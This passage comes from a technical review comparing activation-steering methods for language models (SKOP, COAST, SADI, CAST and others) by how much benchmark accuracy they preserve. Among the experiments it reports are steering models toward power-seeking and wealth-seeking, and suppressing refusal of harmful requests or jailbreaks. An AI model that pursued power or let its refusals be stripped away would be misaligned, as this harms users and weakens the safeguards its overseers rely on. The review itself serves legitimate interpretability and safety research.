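Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version, adapted from AlphaSteer's null space. They found the directions along which keys vary most on ordinary text and removed those directions from r. As they removed more, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K recovered, but the gain on TruthfulQA disappeared. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variance restored accuracy but largely eliminated the steering effect.

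Protecting all of the keys' main directions therefore can't separate the behaviour from the damage. An operator has to block some shifts of attention and allow others.

### SKOP: protecting only the focus set

Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, blocks shifts from the focus set to the tail. It lets steering rearrange attention within each set. To prepare it, they run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of maths, instructions, physical common sense and reading comprehension. For each head, they take differences Δk between the key of a focus token and the key of a tail token, and average their outer products:

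Σ = average of Δk Δkᵀ

The average squared change that steering makes to the gap between focus and tail scores is then

(α² / d) rᵀΣr

The eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues contribute most to this change. SKOP collects as many of them as it takes to cover 90% of the total, as the columns of a matrix U, and removes those directions from the steering vector:

r' = (I − UUᵀ)r

It makes this correction only in the risk heads, the 20% of heads with the highest rᵀΣr / ‖r‖². The other heads receive the original vector. The method has no gate, so it steers on every input.

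Luo and colleagues tested the parts of this design on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at strength 4. The TruthfulQA score below combines truthfulness and informativeness, and accuracy is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Vector in the risk heads | Vector in the other heads | TruthfulQA score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.1 | 72.9% |
| Original | Original | 65.6 | 29.3% |
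| None | Original | 58.2 | 56.6% |
| Original, shortened | Original | 64.5 | 36.4% |
| Projected (SKOP) | Original | 64.1 | 62.6% |
| Original | None | 54.5 | 43.8% |
| Projected | None | 53.5 | 66.9% |
| Removed part | None | 47.8 | 54.5% |
| Removed part, lengthened | None | 52.3 | 28.2% |

The shortened vector is as long as SKOP's projected vector but keeps its original direction. The two produce nearly the same target shift, so this is close to the comparison an operator needs. SKOP recovers (62.6 − 36.4) / (72.9 − 36.4) = 72% of the accuracy lost with the shortened vector, which weaker steering can't explain.

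The last four rows show why the projection works. Within the risk heads, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produces 88% of the original vector's gain on TruthfulQA but only 21% of its accuracy loss. The part it removes adds little truthfulness and lowers accuracy a lot. When the researchers lengthened the removed part to match the part that SKOP keeps, it steered the model, but accuracy fell to 28.2%.

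In the table, turning steering off in the risk heads gives lower accuracy than steering them with the projected vector (56.6% against 62.6%). This is odd because steering those heads interferes with more of the model. Luo and colleagues used only 100 GSM8K problems, so much of the difference could be noise.

SKOP scored 70% on the 100 problems from the power-seeking test. One of its answers wrongly claimed that information was missing. A judge model rated the same answers 2.43 for power-seeking, compared with 2.50 under the unprojected vector and 1.15 without steering. SKOP kept 95% of the unprojected vector's increase in power-seeking and recovered 77% of the lost accuracy on replies that displayed the behaviour. This is direct evidence that a model can reason well while steering is active. In the pizza problem, the power-seeking part of the answer was a closing remark about building influence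 and wealth.

### Finding a fact in a long text

Long texts are a harder test because only a few tokens among thousands are relevant. Luo and colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model must find and repeat a piece of information hidden in a long text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to put its whole reply in double quotation marks, using the average difference between queries with and without that instruction.

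| Length in tokens | Retrieval, unsteered | Retrieval, unprojected vector | Retrieval, SKOP | Quotation marks, unprojected vector | Quotation marks, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| 2K | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| 4K | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 79.8% |
| 8K | 98.3% | 81.7% | 92.1% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| 16K | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% | 36.4% | 71.6% |

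Up to 2K tokens, steering hardly affects retrieval, so SKOP has almost no lost accuracy to recover. From 4K on, SKOP beats the unprojected vector on both measures. At 16K, it recovers 62% of the lost retrieval accuracy and gets the quotation marks right about twice as often. It still scores 9.6 points below the unsteered model, and this gap grows with length.

This result comes from one formatting instruction on one model. Adding quotation marks is a simple task, and steering toward a persona or a value might interfere more with retrieval. Luo and colleagues also tested gated methods, which had very little effect on the formatting.

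### How far the attention account reaches

SKOP depends more on its calibration examples than Luo and colleagues suggest when they call it robust. In truthfulness steering on Llama, the unprojected vector lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.6% to 26.6%. With SKOP, accuracy was 55.5% when the calibration set was mixed, which recovered 88% of the loss. It was only 42.7% when all 4,000 examples came from reading comprehension, which recovered 49%. Even the weaker result is useful, but an operator should calibrate on text that covers the tasks the model will be used for.

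SKOP also applies only to query-space steering, which is a larger restriction. Most of the methods described so far add their vector to the residual stream, where it changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs together, so there is no single term to correct.

Attention weights may also matter less for that kind of steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal through the residual stream in three small models while keeping every attention score at its unsteered level. This reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. The vector acted mainly through the values, which each head combines according to its attention scores.

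The two findings are compatible. Query-space steering can act only by moving attention, while residual-stream steering mostly doesn't need to move it. If moving attention also causes accuracy loss in residual-stream steering, freezing the attention scores could prevent that loss while keeping most of the behaviour. This would require a second, unsteered run of the model to supply the scores. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues concerned the steering effect, so a natural next step would be to measure benchmark accuracy with frozen scores.

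### Choosing the least damaging change

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* takes a more general approach that doesn't depend on attention. If f is the direction of some unrelated feature, steering changes the activation's alignment with it by f·(h' − h). The paper defines collateral damage as the average square of this change over all such features:

D = (h' − h)ᵀ Σ (h' − h)

In this formula, Σ weights each direction by its importance. Listing every feature is impossible, so the method, COAST, estimates Σ as the average of hhᵀ over activations on ordinary text. Changes therefore count for more along directions where activations are usually large. Moving an activation by 2 gives a penalty of 36 along a direction whose average squared value is 9, and a penalty of 4 along one where it is 1.

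COAST keeps the norm fixed and sets the concept score to a chosen value. Many activations meet both conditions because the part unrelated to the concept can point in any direction. COAST starts from the result of a plain rotation and moves it in small steps to reduce D. If all directions had equal weight, the plain rotation would already be the best choice.

Aparin and Gaintseva's results somewhat support this weighting, because COAST penalises the turns of the unrelated part that raised perplexity most in their experiment.

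In the paper's tests on Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlation between the damage measure D and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for D than it looks, because the data points came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering raises D and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the change would correlate with accuracy too.

A comparison with plain rotation tests the weighting directly. Steering was meant to change refusal behaviour, and the table gives averages over the full range of steering strengths.

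| Model | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST | Target success, rotation | Target success, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | 51.67% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | 52.68% | 54.76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | 7.64% | 6.93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | 19.28% | 19.48% |

The methods are practically tied, with accuracy differing by at most 0.33 points on six tests of 100 questions each. COAST scored up to 20 points higher than addition at equal target success, but plain rotation performs about as well as COAST, so little of that advantage can come from the weighting.

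SKOP and COAST both use ordinary text to estimate which changes would harm performance, but only SKOP's estimate made a large difference. A likely reason is that COAST weights a direction by how large activations usually are along it, and later layers may make little use of some large components. SKOP bases its weights on the gap between the tokens a head attends to and the tokens it ignores, which is closer to what the task requires.

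## How much accuracy each method recovers at equal target shift

Papers on steering usually compare a new method with plain steering and a few other methods, often from the same family. Luo and colleagues tested methods from several families on one model, with the same targets and benchmarks. In two of the pairings, both methods shifted the target behaviour by nearly the same amount, so the published scores are enough to calculate the share of lost accuracy recovered.

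### Eight methods on one model

Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and corrigibility, which here means accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, honest or harmless. For every method and target, they tried a range of steering strengths and kept the one with the highest target score. They then ran the benchmarks at that strength and averaged each benchmark's score over the four targets.

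The methods change activations at different points in the model. Plain steering and CAST add a vector to the residual stream. Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds a vector to the output of every attention head, and SADI changes only selected numbers in those outputs. Query steering adds a vector to the queries, and SKOP does the same after removing the parts of the vector that divert attention. Attention-input steering adds a vector before the model computes queries, keys and values, and Angular Steering rotates activations at about the same point.

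| Method | TruthfulQA | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility | GSM8K | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| Plain steering | 76.8 | 2.49 | 2.10 | 2.79 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| ITI | 66.8 | 2.59 | 2.14 | 2.60 | 20.6 | 45.2 | 29.1 | 10.5 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 3.22 | 22.5 | 38.3 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
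| Attention-input steering | 81.6 | 2.91 | 2.25 | 3.01 | 10.2 | 35.5 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Angular Steering | 56.9 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 2.18 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 2.28 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 18.2 |
| SADI | 75.9 | 2.58 | 2.21 | 2.49 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 48.8 | 15.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 3.19 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

The scores for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility are a judge model's ratings from 1 to 4, and the rest are percentages.

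Luo and colleagues rank the methods by their average place across all eight columns, with SKOP first and SADI second. This average is a poor guide to accuracy at equal target shift. Attention-input steering ranks slightly above Angular Steering because it moves the targets so far, even though it scores only 10.2% on GSM8K, compared with 60.5% for Angular Steering.

Some of the accuracy loss probably comes from the model failing to answer at all. Attention-input steering scored 15.8% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%. A model can hardly score that far below chance unless it often gives no valid answer.

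### Recovered shares for SADI and SKOP

SADI and plain steering scored almost the same on TruthfulQA, at 75.9 and 76.8. SADI shifted power-seeking and wealth-seeking somewhat further than plain steering did. It shifted corrigibility only 65% as far, reaching a score of 2.49 against 2.79. Its average shift over the four targets was 101% of plain steering's.

SKOP matches query steering more closely. Its shift was between 94% and 111% of query steering's on each target, and also 101% on average.

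Luo and colleagues don't report recovered shares, but the formula from the opening section gives them. For SADI on GSM8K,

(58.6 − 14.0) / (75.2 − 14.0) = 73%

The middle column below compares SADI with ITI instead of plain steering.

| | SADI against plain steering | SADI against ITI | SKOP against query steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average target shift, relative to the baseline | 101% | 111% | 101% |
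| GSM8K, share recovered | 73% | 70% | 84% |
| HellaSwag, share recovered | 73% | 54% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge, share recovered | 58% | 53% | 96% |
| IFBench, share recovered | 9% | 32% | 92% |

SADI differs from plain steering by selecting what to change and by working on attention-head outputs instead of the residual stream. ITI works on the same outputs without selection, so the two don't differ in site. Compared with ITI, SADI still recovers more than half of the loss on three of the four benchmarks, so the choice of site doesn't explain its whole advantage. But SADI also scales its changes with the input's activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from selection.

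The poor match on corrigibility has a limited effect because corrigibility makes up only a quarter of each benchmark average. If a stronger corrigibility setting had lowered SADI's GSM8K accuracy by another 20 points, its GSM8K average would have dropped by 5 points and its recovered share fallen from 73% to 65%.

SADI scored only 1 point above plain steering on the 300 instruction-following prompts of IFBench, a difference that could easily be noise. CC-Delta, which steers many sparse-autoencoder features together, had its main loss in instruction following. An operator who looked only at multiple-choice and maths scores would have missed this weakness in both methods.

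SKOP recovers a large share of the lost accuracy on every benchmark. Luo and colleagues included 1,000 GSM8K problems in SKOP's calibration text, which could have helped it on GSM8K. But SKOP recovered just as much on the three benchmarks that were not in that text, so the GSM8K problems can't be the main reason for its results.

The matched target scores don't depend entirely on the judge model. Luo and colleagues also had the steered model choose between a true and a false answer to each TruthfulQA question. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.5% with plain steering and 81.0% with SADI, and to 84.4% with query steering and 84.2% with SKOP. They chose the steering strengths separately for this test, so it supports the matching but doesn't check it at the same settings.

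All the GSM8K figures come from 100 problems. One standard error on a single score is 4 to 5 points, which becomes up to 10 percentage points in the recovered shares. SADI and SKOP clearly recover much of the loss, but the gap between 73% and 84% is too small to rank them, especially since each figure has a different baseline.

### The same comparison on Gemma

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B. Plain steering again severely reduced GSM8K accuracy, from 79.0% to 16.8%. SADI scored 55.1%, recovering 62% of the lost accuracy, but some of that recovery comes from weaker steering, since SADI achieved only 73% of plain steering's average shift on this model.

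The SKOP paper's results on Gemma are hard to reconcile. In the main comparison, SKOP moved power-seeking twice as far as query steering (2.25 against 1.93, from an unsteered 1.62) and recovered 78% of the GSM8K loss. In a later ablation, unprojected steering on the same model reached 2.61 for power-seeking. If Luo and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the target, they should have found a setting at least that good in the main comparison. SKOP's benchmark scores are also identical in both places, although one set is averaged over four targets and the other is for power-seeking alone.

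The ablation is still informative because it varies how much of the steering vector SKOP removes. Each accuracy below is an average over the same four benchmarks.

| Share of the harmful variation removed | Power-seeking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.62 | 57.0% |
| None (unprojected vector) | 2.61 | 12.6% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 43.6% |
| 70% | 2.25 | 48.3% |
| 90% (the usual setting) | 2.25 | 50.0% |
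| 99% | 2.09 | 50.6% |

At its usual setting, SKOP kept 64% of the unprojected vector's shift on this model, well below the 95% that Luo and colleagues claim in general. Its mildest setting kept 88% of the shift and recovered 70% of the lost accuracy. Weakening the unprojected vector to 88% of its shift would probably recover less. If the accuracy loss grew with the square of the shift, it would recover about 23%.

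### CAST and Angular Steering

Luo and colleagues' results don't show what share of the lost accuracy CAST and Angular Steering recover at equal target shift. Even at the best strength in the sweep, CAST produced on average only 41% of plain steering's shift, and Angular Steering 48%. A fair comparison would set each against plain steering at a weaker strength that moved the behaviour equally far, but benchmark scores for plain steering were published only at its maximum strength.

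The recovered share depends heavily on what we assume about the missing run. If plain steering's loss on GSM8K grew linearly with the shift, it would lose 29.6 points at 48% of the shift. Angular Steering lost 14.7, so it would have recovered 50%. If the loss grew with the square of the shift, plain steering would lose 14.3 points and Angular Steering would have recovered nothing. The recovered share could also be above 50%. Plain steering's ARC-Challenge score is exactly at chance level, so accuracy may have hit bottom well below the chosen strength, and weaker plain steering could have lost more points than the linear estimate.

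CAST does worse than plain steering under either of the first two guesses. It lost 33.4 points on GSM8K, while plain steering would lose 25.3 under the straight-line guess and 10.4 under the squared one.

CAST and Angular Steering can be compared directly because their average shifts are similar. CAST moved truthfulness and corrigibility a little further, while Angular Steering moved the other two targets further. Angular Steering kept more accuracy on every benchmark, by 18.7 points on both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, 4.7 on HellaSwag and 1.3 on IFBench.

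This is a strange result for a gated method. A gate that stayed shut on benchmark questions would have left GSM8K at 75.2%. Luo and colleagues don't report how often CAST's gate opened, but the scores suggest that it opened frequently. The loss on any benchmark is

loss = (share of questions steered) × (average loss on those questions)

Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points on the problems that CAST steers, so its average loss of 33.4 points over the four targets implies that the gate opened on at least a third of the maths problems. If steering lowered accuracy on those problems by 61.2 points, the average loss under plain steering, the gate opened on about 55% of all the maths problems (33.4/61.2). CAST's low accuracy therefore suggests that its gate was badly calibrated, and doesn't show how well a more accurate gate would do.

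The rotation method in this comparison also uses a gate. Luo and colleagues tested the adaptive variant of Angular Steering, which rotates an activation only if it already points towards the target direction. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from the tokens it skipped rather than from the rotation itself.

### Tests by groups with no method to promote

Luo and colleagues designed one of the methods they compared. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) instead compared five existing methods in *SteeringSafety*, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each model to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less social bias. They then looked for side effects on 18 datasets covering reasoning and behaviours such as sycophancy and moral judgement.

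Two of the methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the activations. DIM sets the component along the mean-difference direction to zero, and ACE sets it to its average value in examples without the behaviour. The other three, including contrastive activation addition, add a vector.

Siu and colleagues measure the target effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If y is the score before steering and y' the score after, both between 0 and 1, then for each target dataset

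effectiveness = (y' − y) / (1 − y)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. They measure side effects, which they call entanglement, as the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √[average of (y' − y)²]

Squaring gives large changes more weight. A 40-point change on one of 16 datasets and a 10-point change on all 16 both give an entanglement of 0.10. Entanglement also counts improvements as side effects, so it doesn't directly measure capability loss.

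They tested every method in three settings. The standard setting discards any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changes the model's predictions on everyday instructions. Another setting drops this filter, and the conditional setting replaces it with a gate like CAST's. The comparison therefore includes both gating and the filter, which is a simpler safeguard.

Steering without the filter was at least as effective at suppressing refusal and reducing hallucination, but entanglement rose sharply, often more than doubling. The gate gave a better trade-off for both targets. On refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering on all three models, with entanglement closer to its level in the standard setting. On hallucination, it was generally more effective than either alternative and raised entanglement only slightly.

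Gating did poorly for social bias. Siu and colleagues suggest that the gate opened too often because prompts about bias look much like the everyday instructions used to set the threshold. Some side effects were also large even with gating. For instance, steering against bias made the models much worse at noticing contradictions in a text.

These results support gating for targets that a gate can detect, but they are weak evidence about accuracy on hard tasks. Siu and colleagues found that reasoning scores fell little under steering, while social behaviours got worse by up to 76% and moral judgement by up to 26%. However, their reasoning questions have single-token answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that steering one feature lowered accuracy by 6 points on MMLU and 40 on GSM8K, so tests with single-token answers can miss most of the harm to multi-step reasoning.

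The steering was also milder than in the other comparison. Siu and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1 and tried strengths from −3 to 3, so methods that add a vector at one layer could add one of length at most 3. On ARC-Challenge, at most 0.4% of answers were invalid in any setting. This narrow range may also explain why the removal methods looked much better. For suppressing refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was 9.4 for ACE and 4.5 for DIM, but no more than 0.3 for any method that adds a vector.

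Such ratios don't replace a comparison at equal shift. If side effects grow faster than the target effect as strength rises, weak steering gets a better ratio than strong steering with the same method. One additive method had a ratio of 8.7 for bias on Qwen, although its effect on bias was small.

Yang and colleagues, who also propose no steering method of their own, make the methods easier to compare by giving them similar setups. All single-point methods steer at layer 20, and nearly every method learns from the same 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of examples for each. The comparison includes Spherical Steering and two ways of choosing a sparse-autoencoder feature, all of which compute their edit directly from activations, without training it. Methods of this kind generally had a worse trade-off than methods that train the steering direction or the edit. The result is especially discouraging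 for sparse-autoencoder features, because Yang and colleagues took their concepts from a list of such features.

One trained method combines a learned direction with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. On Gemma 2 9B, steering every layer with this method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and worsened side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

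Yang and colleagues also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target effect often persisted, but side effects tended to grow, mainly because replies became less fluent and less relevant.

### Combining methods

The four families change different things, so an operator could use several at once. The clearest test of a combination is GAPS, which chooses coordinates within each token after a gate has chosen the tokens. When the goal was to remove a concept, adding GAPS protected MMLU accuracy on Qwen3 1.7B but made little difference on Gemma 3 4B. Fereidouni and colleagues' results suggest that GAPS had little to recover on Gemma because CAST and DSAS already kept MMLU accuracy close to its unsteered level over most of the range.

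On Qwen, the gates protected MMLU less well, and GAPS helped at low and moderate strengths. At high strengths, CAST did worse than plain steering. CAST with GAPS also declined there, because GAPS acts only after CAST has selected which tokens to steer and can't correct a wrong selection. CAST may have done poorly partly because its gate sometimes fails to open when it should. Making up for those misses takes stronger steering, which also applies to any MMLU question where the gate opens by mistake.

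Eshraghi and colleagues compared token-selection rules while also steering along sparse-autoencoder features and restoring each activation's original length. Every rule used the same direction and corrections, so the experiment can't show how much the sparse features or the length restoration contributed. Even with both, steering every token towards fear doubled the perplexity of Gemma's text, so they weren't enough without token selection.

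A gate should combine well with a projection like SKOP's, because the gate avoids steering inputs that don't need it and the projection reduces the loss on inputs that are steered. Suppose plain steering lowers accuracy by 20 points, the gate opens by mistake on 5% of ordinary inputs, and the projection recovers 84% of the loss wherever steering is on. Accuracy would then fall by 3.2 points on steered inputs and by an average of 0.16 points across ordinary inputs.

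| Method | Average loss on ordinary inputs | Loss where steering is on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 20 points | 20 points |
| Gate only | 1 point | 20 points |
| Projection only | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Gate and projection | 0.16 points | 3.2 points |

This assumes that the two savings are independent, which may not be true. The inputs that wrongly trigger a gate resemble the target, and steering could reduce accuracy on them more or less than on other inputs. Luo and colleagues didn't test SKOP with a gate.

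### Why results for the same method disagree

CAST has now appeared in enough papers to show how much depends on who runs a test.

| Test by | Target | Result with CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Refusing jailbreaks | GSM8K fell to 0% on all three models |
| Luo and colleagues | Four behaviours | GSM8K fell from 75.2% to 41.8% |
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | Less toxicity | MMLU stayed within 2 points of normal on all three models |
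| Fereidouni and colleagues | Removing a concept | MMLU held up on one model, but fell below plain steering's on the other at high strength |
| Siu and colleagues | Refusal, hallucination, bias | Better trade-off for the first two targets, poor results for bias |

The gate differs between these tests because each group fits CAST's condition vector and threshold to its own examples. Siu and colleagues, for instance, reuse one of the candidate steering vectors as the condition vector. The groups also chose settings differently. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues considered only settings that kept MMLU nearly intact, while Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength without regard to the benchmarks.

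In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, LoRA fine-tuning moved most of the targets less than plain steering did, but still lowered GSM8K accuracy to 29.0%. It lost more accuracy with more training examples. In the AxBench results for Gemma 2 9B, however, LoRA scored above all the steering methods. The contrast may reflect differences in targets and in how carefully each group tuned LoRA, which neither was proposing.

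The designers of one of the tested methods ran most of the comparisons discussed so far. They know how to tune their own method and may spend less effort on the others. Their results may still be right, and some include strong controls, such as the shortened vector in SKOP's tests. But a large lead over a rival method deserves less trust than a large lead over a well-controlled version of their own method.

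The share of lost accuracy that a method recovers can't be compared directly across papers, because the test conditions differ. DSAS recovered 78% of a 5-point MMLU loss on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a gate that should keep steering almost off for exam questions. SKOP recovered 84% of a 53-point GSM8K loss on a model five times as large, with steering on throughout.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly ones below 10 billion. Larger models could be more robust to steering, or steering could cause more errors over their longer chains of reasoning.

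### What a fair test would look like

A decisive test would compare plain steering, one or two methods from each family and a few combinations, using the same models and training examples for all of them. Where possible, the methods would also use the same layer and the same part of the model. Those that can't would have a separate baseline, such as query steering for SKOP.

The researchers would run each method over its full range of strengths, measure target score and accuracy at every setting, and plot a degradation curve. They could then read off each method's accuracy at the same target scores, for instance a quarter, half and three-quarters of the largest shift that plain steering achieves. The figures for Angular Steering show that interpolating between two nearby settings is much safer than drawing a line from no steering to full strength. If a method never reached a target score,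 the researchers would report the highest score it reached instead of a recovered share.

The target scale needs fixed reference points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* sets them by scoring the unsteered model under both a benign and a malicious system prompt. The gap between the two scores is how much behaviour steering has to restore. The paper also checks the judge's ratings by having the judge compare pairs of replies directly, which guards against quirks of the rating scale.

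To evaluate a gated method, researchers need more than a single benchmark score. They would record whether the gate opened, or how far, for every input. They could then report false alarms separately for each benchmark, because a gate can be accurate on everyday instructions and fail on maths. They would also report misses, and the model's accuracy on steered inputs and on unsteered inputs.

The questions on which a gate opens may still be unusually easy or hard. Holding the gate open on every question would remove this problem. If accuracy is then as low as under plain steering at the same target shift, the gate preserves accuracy only on the inputs it leaves unsteered. The same test would show whether a token-selection or sparse-feature method preserves accuracy while steering, or mainly by staying inactive on exam questions.

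The capability tests should include tasks that require sustained work, such as GSM8K, instruction following and retrieval from long texts, as well as multiple-choice questions. They also need enough questions, because at 75% accuracy the standard error is 4.3 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. Even with 1,000 questions, if plain steering loses only 10 points, the uncertainty in the share of that loss a method recovers could be as large as 20 percentage points. Comparing methods on the same questions would reduce this uncertainty.

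Researchers should choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another. When Raj did this for plain steering, only 9 of the 24 settings that had met the 1-point limit on capability loss passed the check on fresh data. Raj also compared each steering vector with controls, including a vector of the same length and one made from examples with shuffled labels. Similar controls would show whether a method preserves the model's capabilities or simply steers it less. The comparison should also include a well-written prompt, since it takes little effort and has so far been hard to beat.

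Yang and colleagues have released code that sweeps the strength of each adjustable method and measures a wide range of side effects. Their 23 methods don't include CAST, DSAS, StMP, SKOP or CC-Delta, so a practical first step toward a comparison at equal target shift would be to add these and log when each gate opens.
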